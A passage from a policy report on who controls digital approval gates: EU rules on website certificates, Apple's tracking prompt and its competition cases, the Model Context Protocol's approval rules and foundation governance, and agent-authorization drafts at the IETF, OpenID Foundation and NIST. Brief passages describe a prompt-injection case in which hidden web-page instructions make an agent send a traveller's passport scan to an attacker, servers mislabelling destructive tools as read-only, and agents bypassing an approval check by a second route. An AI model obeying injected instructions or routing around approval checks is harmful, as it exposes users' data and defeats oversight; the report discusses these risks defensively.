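Article 45 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires browser makers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) and display the identity data "in a user-friendly manner". Small browser makers are exempt for their first five years. The article also forbids mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the law, whereas Google and Apple have governed other certificates by adding requirements.

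Security researchers objected while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text. Last Chance for eIDAS's *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a page from the campaign against the article, explains that a trusted issuer can sign a certificate for any site. If browsers had to trust every issuer that a member state designated, a malicious issuer could impersonate a bank or an email service and read the traffic, and browsers might be unable to remove it. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) added that browsers' existing requirements were in some respects stricter than the proposal's, and called the text ambiguous.

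Supporters thought the danger was exaggerated. ESD (2023), a group of European issuers, pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign an industry statement against the compromise, and that Firefox had 3% of the market. Firefox's market share doesn't affect whether interception is possible. Dikshit et al. (2025) report in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, a study of the controversy, that some of the article's defenders called the critics' arguments disinformation.

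The European Commission replies that a browser can display a company's identity without giving up control over security. The final law adopts that position in its preamble, which leaves browser makers free to secure connections and check domains as they think best. The Commission restated it in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which sets the technical standards. These standards allow a site to keep its ordinary certificate and bind a QWAC to it. The browser can then judge the ordinary certificate by its own root store and use the QWAC only to show a name.

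This largely answers the interception argument, provided browsers use the separation. It also creates work because certificate software will have to generate a new binding each time the ordinary certificate changes, according to Feisty Duck, which covers web security. With a 47-day limit, that is about eight times a year.

If Google lost confidence in a qualified issuer, as it did in Entrust, it could still reject the issuer's ordinary certificates. To stop recognising the issuer's QWACs, Google would need "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or loss of integrity affecting identified certificates, and a six-year pattern of unmet promises might not qualify. Google would also have to notify the Commission, the national supervisor and the issuer in writing. If the supervisor investigated and left the certificates' qualified status in place, it would ask Google to end its measures.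 A public authority can therefore review a platform's refusal to recognise QWACs, a review Entrust did not have.

The Commission adopted the standards in December 2025, seven months after the legal deadline, and they apply from 6 January 2027. Mozilla has started preparing. Keeler's entry in its bug tracker, *enable QWACs by default on desktop*, records a change that turns on QWAC recognition in the code for Firefox 153, a mid-2026 version. Browser makers still control secure connections but have lost some control over what the user sees.

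### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) with iOS 14.5 in April 2021. Before tracking a person, an app must show Apple's prompt requesting permission "to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". The developer can add a sentence of explanation but can't change the question. The person can choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow".

If the user refuses, iOS withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple's rules also forbid tracking by other means, such as matching email addresses, but iOS can't detect what a company does on its servers. In a 2022 study, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the prompt, and found nine that used server-side code to produce a shared identifier anyway. Apple's control worked only where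 apps had to go through iOS, just as the approval check for agents failed when they reached Gmail by a second route.

Apple's own advertising never triggers this prompt. Apple defines tracking as linking data from different companies, and its ads in the App Store draw on data that Apple already holds. Since iOS 15, Apple has used a separate screen to ask users whether to turn on "Personalized Ads" and to describe the benefits. Before that, the setting was on by default, and the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million over that default in December 2022.

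Estimates of how many people allow tracking differ widely. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry put the figure at about 4% in the US and 12% worldwide, while AppsFlyer, another measurement company, reported around 40%. Both firms found that most people did not allow tracking. Much of the gap arises because AppsFlyer counted people who had seen a prompt, while Flurry also counted people who had switched off all tracking requests in their settings.

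Meta told investors in February 2022 that ATT would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had been campaigning against ATT, but independent economists also found damage. Guy Aridor and colleagues estimated that click-through rates fell by more than a third for Meta ads that relied on data from outside Meta's apps. Apple's own advertising business grew over the same period, and its share of iPhone app downloads that came from clicking an ad rose from 17% to 58% within a year, according to the analytics company Branch. That growth would be a predictable result of ATT whether or not Apple wanted it.

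### The competition cases

Apple has a serious privacy defence. Before ATT, many people didn't know that unrelated companies were combining records of what they did on their phones, and to refuse, they had to find a setting that few knew about. Apple argues that it holds itself to a higher standard than it sets for others, because it doesn't buy or merge such records for its own ads. The French competition authority refused to suspend ATT before its launch in 2021, and when it later fined Apple, it still accepted the prompt's aim.

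It objected to how Apple had built the prompt. European privacy law requires people to know who wants their data and why, and Apple's prompt doesn't tell them enough, so an app must also show its own consent screen. Users can prevent tracking by refusing once, but they have to accept twice to allow it. If 60% of people accepted each screen, and their answers were independent, only 36% would accept both. The CNIL had advised that slight changes to Apple's prompt would let it collect legally valid consent, so the second screen was avoidable.

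In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million for conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. It found that asking users to consent twice was unnecessary and disproportionate, and especially harmful to small publishers that depend on advertising. It also objected that Apple had not initially asked for consent in its own apps. The decision didn't order any specific change to the prompt. Apple takes in €150 million in about four hours, so the fine alone gave it little reason to change the prompt.

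Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally and that developers should have been able to get consent in one step without loss of privacy. Apple said it would appeal.

Germany's Bundeskartellamt made the broadest case, in a preliminary assessment in February 2025. It questioned Apple's definition of tracking, which doesn't cover Apple's own combining of data from the App Store, Apple accounts and devices. It counted up to four consecutive consent screens for an outside app and at most two for Apple. It also found that the wording encouraged users to accept Apple's request and refuse the others. The authority was seeking changes and had imposed no fine. In October 2025, Apple warned that pressure from European regulators might force it to withdraw ATT in Europe. In December,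 the Bundeskartellamt began consulting publishers and advertisers on Apple's offer to make the prompts more alike and simplify consent for developers.

### From certificates and prompts to delegations

A certificate lets the traveller's browser confirm that it has reached the airline's real site, but a dishonest shop can also have a valid certificate. A root store for agents would likewise identify whose software is calling, but not what the traveller had delegated to it. Her agent could exceed its $300 limit while its certificate remained valid.

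Expiry is more useful as a model. The 2025 ballot argues that revocation can't be relied on at the scale of the web, because the browser has to query a third party that may respond slowly or not at all, whereas it can read an expiry date by itself. A permission to rebook a flight that lapses after an hour would also stop working even if the traveller's cancellation never reached the airline. Renewal is harder for an agent, though, because only the traveller knows whether she still wants the flight, while software can check who controls a domain every ten days without involving anyone. If her permissions expire too quickly, the extra prompts will bring back consent fatigue.

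Most companies that agents deal with are easier to avoid than Chrome. A phone's operating system is more like Chrome, since an agent may need to go through it to reach every app.

Most browser makers had no certificates of their own to sell, although Google does run an issuer. A platform with its own assistant has a conflict of interest more like Apple's. Apple's definition of tracking left out its own advertising, so it didn't need an explicit exemption from ATT. A platform could likewise exempt its own assistant by requiring a second confirmation only for "third-party agents".

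ATT's opt-in rates are a poor guide to how people will treat agents, because people who refuse tracking can keep using the app as before, while people who refuse to let an agent buy a ticket don't get the ticket. How long the competition cases over ATT took is more relevant. The first fine came almost four years after the prompt appeared, and the Italian one nearly nine months after that. A small agent company losing customers because of extra prompts might well go out of business before it won a case.

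## The Model Context Protocol and the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools. MCP specifies the messages that an application and a tool exchange. It recommends that a person be able to stop an action, but the application's maker designs the approval prompt and decides when to show it. Apple, by contrast, wrote the question in its tracking prompt and made every app use it.

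### What MCP standardises

If ten AI applications each had to connect to the same 50 services, their makers would have to write 500 separate connections. A common protocol would reduce that to 60 implementations, one for each application and each service.

The Model Context Protocol overview defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a chatbot or a programming tool. A client inside the host manages each connection. The server is a program that offers a service's data and tools.

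Suppose the traveller's airline runs an MCP server. Her application's client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model reads the list and picks a tool called "change_booking". The client then sends the server the tool's name and inputs, such as the flight number, and the server returns a result or an error.

An approval prompt should appear after the model chooses an action and before the client sends the request, but MCP has no message for that step. The airline therefore receives the same request whether the traveller considered the $340 fare carefully, approved it without thinking or never saw a prompt.

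### Must and should

The specification uses capitalised key words with the meanings that the IETF gave them. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" allows a developer to do otherwise for a good reason. In the current version, dated 28 July 2026, the main provisions on approval are:

| Subject | Must | Should | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool call | No requirement to ask | Let a person deny calls, ask for confirmation, show the inputs first | Which calls need a prompt, and what it looks like |
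| Authorization, where a service uses it | Follow OAuth 2.1, reject tokens meant for other servers | Ask only for the scopes an operation needs | Whether to use it at all, and the design of the consent page |
| Requests for user input | Identify the server, offer ways to decline and cancel | Make clear what information the server wants and why | Whether to support such requests, and their layout |
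| Tool labels | Treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | No rule on how much weight to give them | Which servers to trust, and what a label changes |

The central recommendation in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is that "there **SHOULD** always be a human in the loop". The document adds that the protocol does not mandate any specific way of interacting with the user.

The overview in the draft that preceded the July release states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This seems stricter, but the "must" is in lower case, and the document gives its key words their special meaning only in capitals. It also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Anthropic could therefore make automated review the default in Claude Code in August without a change to MCP.

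Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a service that adopts it must follow strict rules. The airline's server must check that each access token was issued for it, so a hotel's server cannot reuse the traveller's hotel token there. If her token covers only reading bookings and the agent tries to change one, the airline's server should refuse the request and name the missing scope. The application can then request a token with that scope, and the traveller can approve it on the airline's login page. MCP does not cover the design of that page, so the airline decides whether it shows a $300 limit.

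OAuth records a user's consent only once, when the user grants access. A post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog points out that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user did not foresee, and makes the agent's own software responsible for checking whether the user still agrees. At work, employees may not see a consent page at all. Descope, which sells login software, describes an official MCP extension that lets an employer's identity system decide which applications may reach which servers.

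A server can also ask the user a question during a tool call, a feature called elicitation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the airline can have the application display a form, for example to confirm the $340 fare. The application reports whether the traveller accepted, declined or closed the window without choosing. Servers must not use forms to collect passwords or payment credentials. The traveller enters those on a web page instead. The application must show her the page's full address and get her consent before opening it, and it must not be able to see what she types there.

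Changes in July made these questions easier to use. A server no longer has to hold a connection open while it waits for an answer. It can reply that it needs input, and the client can repeat the call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this will let its tools ask for confirmation of the cost of a new project or of a query that would delete data.

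### "Read-only" and "destructive"

MCP lets a server attach four labels, called annotations, to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, can make destructive changes, is safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with outside systems. An application might skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

The defaults are cautious. If the airline omits the labels, an application should assume that a tool can change and destroy data, that repeating a call to it is unsafe, and that it deals with outside systems. Many servers omit the labels, and applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations.

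A dishonest server can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes the user's files, so the specification requires applications to distrust labels from untrusted servers. But the application's maker decides which servers to trust. A maker could let fare searches on its own travel service run without a prompt, require one for the same searches on a competitor's, and still comply with MCP. According to the post, most applications do not yet make such distinctions; they trust any server the user has installed.

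Even an accurate label can mislead, because it describes a single tool and the risk can come from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. A tool that searches the traveller's email is read-only, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, hidden instructions on a page could make it send her passport scan to an attacker.

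### Who controls the gate

MCP's specification is open, but the application's maker controls the approval prompt before an ordinary tool call. An airline, for example, can add its own approval step with a form or a web page.

The form is weak evidence of approval because the application both displays the question and reports the answer, and the "accept" message contains no proof that a person clicked anything. An airline that wants better evidence can send the traveller to its own site, where it must check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request. This approval step works even if the application's maker has turned off all its own prompts.

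The application doesn't have to support either method, though, and a server must not send a type of request the application hasn't declared it can handle. The airline can still refuse the booking, but it then loses the sale. MCP also doesn't specify who pays for a mistaken $340 ticket. It recommends that applications log tool use for audit but doesn't set out what the log should contain.

People at the security firm Zenity coordinate a specification called ACS that deals more directly with this gap. It covers runtime control, which means checking an agent's actions while it works. A shared format for these checks could let an employer apply one set of rules to agents from several makers, whereas MCP leaves each maker to build its own checks. But the makers would have to build support for the format into their products. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in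 what companies come to regard as adequate control.

### The handover to the Linux Foundation

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. The payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to programming agents.

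The handover changed MCP's ownership more than its management. *MCP Foundation 2026*, from mcp.directory, notes that the protocol now belongs to a Linux Foundation entity and that the new foundation's board handles strategic investment. The maintainers kept their positions and their procedure for considering proposals. New contributions to the code and specification are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including competitors, copy and modify them.

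Companies pay to join the foundation, and what they pay determines their role in it. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these fees to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A seat on the governing board and one on the technical committee |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for one shared seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Taking part in working groups and nominating people to committees |
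| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Taking part in projects, without a vote |

The eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation limits the tier to eight members and lists it as unavailable, so a ninth company cannot buy a place.

The foundation began with 49 members, according to It's FOSS, and had 146 in February 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports 190 in May, and there were 247 in August. This growth added no seats to the technical committee, where the Platinum members, about 3% of the August membership, hold every vote.

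The Gold members have the strongest grounds for complaint. The Agentic AI Foundation started with 18 of them and added 18 in February and four in May. If none left, the 40 companies owed $8 million at the listed price and shared one board seat, while the Platinum members owed $2.8 million and had eight seats. In July, the foundation's *Governing Board* page listed David Nalley of AWS as chair, a Google manager as treasurer, and Zhong Wu of Shopify as the Gold members' representative. It listed someone from every Platinum company except Block.

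The technical committee reviews proposals to add projects to the foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's application guide, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members before it goes to the board for a final decision, so five of the eight companies can send a project forward and four can block it. If someone proposed a common format for proving that a user had approved a purchase, the companies voting on it would include several that both make agents and sell the cloud services agents run on.

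### Who can change the protocol

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by submitting a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and they also approve major revisions. The foundation's board and technical committee do not write the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules let its two Lead Maintainers veto any decision and appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. Both work at Anthropic. They are David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP, and Den Delimarsky, whose promotion the project announced in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

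Two of the other six Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton, also work at Anthropic, so the company employs four of the group's eight members. The other four include Clare Liguori of AWS, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who all joined Soria Parra at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers have to approve it. With eight people in the group, that takes six votes. Anthropic's four employees could block an amendment but would need at least two members from elsewhere to pass one. Under the written rules this safeguard is fragile, because the Lead Maintainers can also replace the people whose votes they need. The Linux Foundation entity must also approve any amendment.

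The rules reserve no seats for companies. Maintainers serve as individuals, with no term limit, and keep their positions if they change jobs. This gives them some independence from their employers, but a company can also gain influence by hiring them. The Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their decisions publicly, and the project must record its decisions on a server that all maintainers can read.

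### Neutral steward or vendors' club

The strongest evidence for neutrality is that Anthropic's competitors use and help to write MCP. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation, and ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support it. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the foundation's neutral structure for this cooperation. But the extension came out only seven weeks after the handover and built on earlier work by OpenAI and a community project, so the companies might well have cooperated anyway. Nalley, who is board chair and an AWS employee, also has reason to present the foundation favourably.

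The foundation is also not much of a chokepoint, because calls go from the application to the service without passing through it.

Critics object that influence over the foundation costs money. The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards, that it "looks like a pay for access model". In the same thread, Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that such fees mostly pay for staff, and linked to the fees that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge. This answers the complaint about membership fees, but not the complaint that eight companies have all the votes on a committee. Smaller members have also had trouble using their rights. Pineda (2026), in *A Stronger Voice*, an article on the foundation's site, admits that their route to contributing "stayed foggy".

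Google and Microsoft can use their votes to help decide what else the foundation adopts, but neither can override a Lead Maintainer on the text of MCP. Anthropic's employees have that power, though the company paid no more for its membership than the other seven.

### A dispute over labels

The maintainers settled a disagreement about approval, over tool labels, with a compromise. Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's other inventor, asked how an application could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, later a Core Maintainer, argued that applications should ignore all labels from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. In March 2025, the maintainers added the labels as hints and let each application decide how much weight to give them.

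The developer documentation retains part of Hosmer's position. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* advises that applications should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. The compromise let application makers keep their discretion and spared small services from labeling every tool. It did much less for companies that wanted the same warning to appear in every application.

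The maintainers settled all this before the foundation existed, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether the foundation is neutral. The disagreement has since resumed. By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new labels or related features, including one on trust and sensitive data by people at OpenAI and Microsoft-owned GitHub. Many companies that deploy agents want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as an obstacle and prefer to run the agent in a restricted environment.

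Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July changes, includes none of the five proposals. One of them had the support of two Platinum members and still missed the release, which counts against the idea that large vendors can simply buy changes. Its absence doesn't show that Anthropic blocked it, since it was still a draft in March. A maintainer had raised a fair technical objection to another of the five, asking how an application would behave differently if it had the new labels.

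The July release did make a much more disruptive change by removing the sessions that linked one call to the next. Developers who relied on sessions had to rewrite their software, while Cloudflare supported the new version from the first day. The maintainers also adopted a rule that features must stay for at least 12 months after being marked for removal, which will give smaller companies more time to adapt. They removed sessions without that notice, although a server can still support older versions.

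Neither case pitted Anthropic against the other large members. If a Lead Maintainer vetoed something that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS all wanted, those four could fork MCP under its licence, and they have enough customers between them to make many services follow. That threat probably restrains Anthropic more than the voting rules do.

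## Agent identity and authorization at the IETF, the OpenID Foundation and NIST

MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, so it inherits OAuth's gaps. Three organisations are trying to fill them: the IETF, which maintains OAuth; the OpenID Foundation, which writes identity standards that build on it; and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes technical guidance.

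### How each body reaches agreement

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list and submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft has no standing until a working group adopts it. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. Senior engineers review the text before the IETF publishes it. The process often takes years, and nobody has to implement the result.

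The OpenID Foundation has members who vote on its specifications. A working group writes each specification, and people who want the group to act on their comments must first sign a contribution agreement. The last stage is 60 days of public review and 14 days of voting, according to *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification*. The Authorization API is a common format for one program to ask another whether to allow an action. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that 81 members voted to approve it, one objected and 25 abstained. The Foundation has 378 members and a quorum of 20%, so approval by about a fifth of the membership was enough.

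That last stage took 81 days, and a late correction can mean repeating the review. In September 2026 another working group decided to revise a specification during its public review and had to start again with 15 days of internal review and another 60 days of public review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Latest News*. The Foundation can't force anyone to use its specifications either. It offers a free test suite, and companies that pass can certify their own products.

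NIST staff publish a draft or a list of questions, collect comments and decide what to keep. Private companies do not have to follow the result, at least until a customer or regulator asks them to.

### The gaps in OAuth

OAuth works well when one organisation runs all the systems and the user is present, according to South's white paper of October 2025. It works less well when an agent crosses from one company's systems to another's, keeps working for hours after the user has left, or serves several people at once. For instance, no popular protocol handles an agent in a shared chat channel that may take questions from one employee who is allowed to see the payroll and another who isn't. OAuth also lacks a clear way to narrow a permission each time one agent passes part of a job to another. Agents that operate web pages the way a person does bypass these controls, because the controls protect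 the interfaces meant for software.

South expects consent fatigue to worsen as users face thousands of authorization requests. Granting broad permission in advance would mean fewer requests, but it conflicts with the principle of giving software no more access than it needs. South proposes letting written policies settle routine actions and contacting the user through a separate channel, such as a phone, only when an action is unusual.

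Deciding what counts as unusual is hard. A first trip to Japan looks unusual for a traveller who normally flies within Europe, even if she has planned it for months, while a thief who books her regular flight goes unnoticed. A fixed limit such as $300 avoids this problem for the purchases it covers. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee careful answers, as Yan found when a model screened the actions first.

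The white paper was compiled by a community group, which was not allowed to turn it into a protocol. The OpenID Foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* explains that community groups discuss gaps and pass them to working groups, which write the specifications. Eight months later the AuthZEN working group, which had produced the Authorization API, approved two drafts relevant to agents. According to the OpenID Foundation (2026), one covers authorization for MCP tools, and the other covers actions that a policy can't authorize until something else, such as an approval, has happened. If the policy could return an answer other than yes or no, the airline's server could hold the $340 purchase until the traveller replied.

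### Three proposals, two of them called AAuth

Other engineers have also written drafts, and DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the IETF's OAuth group. After the IETF's November 2026 meeting, the identity consultant Heather Flanagan chose three proposals to compare. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) notes with some exasperation that two of them share a name, although their authors worked independently.

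*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a new protocol for agents instead of extending OAuth 2.0, whose specification Hardt edited. A separate proposal also called *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth to agents that people reach by phone or text message. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), a guide to combining existing standards.

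| | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth | AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | Signed requests with short-lived tokens | Personal details from the caller, in exchange for an OAuth token | A short-lived credential and an OAuth token |
| Who approves | The user, through a server she chooses, or the service itself | The company's authorization server, plus an employee for sensitive actions | The authorization server, after asking the user if it sees a need |
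| Where the person is asked | On her server's consent page or in its app | The employee is asked in an app or chat | On a login page or her phone |
| Who could refuse the agent | The agent's provider, the user's server or the service | The company | The authorization server or the service |
| Status in December 2026 | Individual draft, and an input to OpenID Foundation work | Expired | Adopted by an IETF working group |

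### A server that represents the user

Under OAuth, an application normally registers with each service in advance, and the identifier it gets from Google doesn't work at GitHub. But an agent may first encounter a service in the middle of a task. Hardt therefore proposes giving every agent its own cryptographic key, which any service can check. The user gets a "person server", a service of her choice that vouches for her, asks for her consent and keeps a record.

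Suppose the traveller's agent asks the airline to change her booking. The airline replies that it needs to know whom the agent acts for, so the agent fetches a person token from her person server. This token lasts an hour at most and grants no permission, but it lets the airline recognise her as the same customer as before. The airline then issues a second token describing the access required, and the agent takes it to the person server. The server checks with the traveller if necessary and issues a third token, which the agent shows to the airline. The airline still applies its own rules before changing the booking.

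The consent page must separate the airline's description of the request from the agent's, because "the agent chooses the words and gains from being believed". The traveller can also send a question back to the agent before she decides. Hardt requires a limit on these exchanges and recommends five rounds.

To reduce the number of prompts, she can approve a "mission", a plain-language description of the agent's task. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two with a budget of around $5,000, in which the agent must propose an itinerary before booking. The person server compares each later request with the mission and the agent's actions so far. The airline receives only a hash, a short code computed from the mission's text, so it can't read or enforce a $300 limit, and the limit holds only if the person server interprets the mission correctly.

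It also holds only if the airline consults the person server. Hardt lets each service choose among five ways of granting access, two of which don't involve the person server. An airline that prefers its own login and consent page can choose one of those two, and the traveller's mission then has no effect on the sale. For actions that involve no outside service, such as changing a file, the agent is supposed to ask the person server first, but that doesn't physically stop an agent that never asks.

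The operator of a person server can see, among other things, which services the agent uses and what access it requests. Hardt answers that users choose their server and can switch at any time. That choice matters less if services accept only a few servers. Airlines don't have to trust every person server, just as browsers don't trust every certificate issuer, and a small airline may well accept only the servers that its largest competitors accept. A few big login providers could then be in much the same position as the browser makers.

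### Approval by phone

Rosenberg and White start from a case where the traveller instead phones the airline and the airline's own AI agent answers. She can't visit a login page during a phone call. Companies have usually given such agents a service account that can reach every customer's records. If the agent confuses two customers, or a caller tricks it, it can act on the wrong person's account.

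Their agent instead collects details such as the caller's name, date of birth and last four digits of her social security number. It sends them to the company's authorization server, which issues a token for that one customer if everything matches. This offers protection because most wrong combinations match nobody. Suppose an airline identifies a million customers by four digits and a date of birth. With 10,000 possible codes and about 25,000 dates, there are 250 million combinations, so a random one would match some customer about once in 250 tries, whereas four digits alone would match about 100 customers every time.

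This protects customers from a model's mistakes, but much less from a thief who already has their details. In October 2026 Denmark's government announced that intruders had accessed the names, addresses and identity numbers of about 8.8 million people. The OpenID Foundation argued in an article on the breach that knowing such facts is inadequate proof of identity.

For sensitive actions such as transferring funds, Rosenberg and White add approval by a "live agent", meaning a human customer-service employee. The authorization server shows the employee what access the AI agent is requesting and the agent's stated reason. The design suits a company that wants to control its own agent, but it gives the traveller no way to send hers. The draft was also unfinished when it expired in April 2026. Its section on exchanging personal details for a token begins "Details to be filled in".

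### Moving the approval gate to the authorization server

AIMS treats an agent like any other program running on a server. Each agent gets a unique identifier and credentials that expire quickly. The model inside the agent must never have access to those credentials, so a malicious web page can't cause it to reveal them. When the agent acts for someone, its OAuth token identifies both the agent and that person.

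If the airline's authorization server requires confirmation for a $340 purchase, it can refuse the request or get the traveller's approval through a notification on her phone. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to turn that click into an approval granted by the authorization server. This requirement would fix the weakness in MCP's forms, where the same application displays the question and reports the answer. It would also move the final decision from the agent's maker to whoever runs the authorization server.

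AIMS acknowledges that the protocol it recommends for confirmation by phone fits badly when the need for confirmation arises halfway through a task. It deliberately leaves each deployment to decide which actions need confirmation, and advises against standardising that policy in this document. An airline could therefore require phone confirmation for every purchase by a rival's agent and none for purchases by its own assistant, and still follow AIMS.

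Their rules for logs are more specific. A log must record the agent, the user, the action, the decision and the time. It does not have to include the prompt, which the traveller would want in a dispute over $40.

By September 2026 the IETF's working group on software workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted AIMS, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, as the basis for its own document. AIMS is the furthest along of the three proposals at the IETF, though its July text was meant as informational guidance and added no new protocol. Hardt's proposal, last updated in late September, was still an individual draft. It may advance faster at the OpenID Foundation, where it is an input to the Foundation's work but not a Foundation specification.

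### NIST's initiative

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the “AI Agent Standards Initiative” for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), the initiative aims for people to adopt AI agents with confidence and for the agents to work securely on their users' behalf.

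ANSI, which coordinates American standards bodies, describes three strands of the initiative in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). First, NIST will help industry develop agent standards and support US leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it will encourage open-source protocols. Third, it will fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. The first two strands leave companies and open-source projects to write most of the standards and protocols.

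NIST had already asked in January for information on how to secure agents, with answers due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists two more deadlines: 20 March for submissions to listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about identity. The concept paper suggested a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. A business that wanted to answer all three requests had to do so within 24 days, which is harder for a start-up with five engineers than for a company with a policy department.

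NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since released a report on how federal agencies and cloud providers should protect tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. The OpenID Foundation welcomed the report. All three proposals depend on tokens, so a stolen token could defeat any of them, although a thief would also need the agent's key to use one of Hardt's.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

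NIST can't fine an airline for ignoring its guidance, but a government department can refuse to buy from an airline that does. The Pentagon's contracts already require American defence contractors to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information and to pass them on to many subcontractors. If federal agencies did the same for agent approvals, a company selling them travel software would have to comply, and would then have little reason to build a second, weaker approval system for its other customers.

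Private contracts can have the same effect without any government purchase. To limit its own risk, a bank can require its suppliers to follow NIST's standards, and a small agent company that needs the bank's business has to accept. Pillsbury tells financial institutions that those who take part early may help shape the standards before these affect procurement and supervision. Pillsbury is a law firm promoting its services, but its reasoning is sound, because companies that join late will have to follow rules their competitors helped to write.

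Courts can also give voluntary guidance legal weight. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Even without such a law, a judge deciding who should bear the extra $40 could treat published guidance as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. An airline that had skipped a recommended confirmation would then have to explain why. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give NIST a role in law.

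### "US leadership" and the Chinese drafts

Because the first strand mentions "US leadership", the initiative can be read as part of the rivalry with China. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the initiative as an attempt to put agents at the centre of American technology dominance.

In a standards body, leadership mostly means supplying the chairs, the editors and the first working software. NIST can help American companies hear of proposals early and agree on a position, the two advantages that Büthe and Mattli identified. But this leadership doesn't let the US government exclude anyone, because Huawei can implement a published IETF specification as freely as OpenAI can.

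Chinese companies are also writing drafts for the same working groups. Employees of China Mobile, Huawei and CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain, wrote *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), which lists ways OAuth fails to meet agents' needs. In *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026), both at Huawei, proposed their own approach to agent identity to the group that later adopted AIMS. The six people who wrote AIMS all work for American companies, but the working group now controls the text, and Huawei's engineers can object to it on the same terms as anyone else.

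Some drafts have authors from both Chinese and American companies. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has three authors from Alibaba, one from Cisco, and Aaron Parecki of the American identity company Okta. Parecki also co-wrote AIMS, and both drafts are dated 6 July 2026. The Alibaba draft covers evidence of the user's consent and chains of delegation, two of the most important problems for any approval layer.

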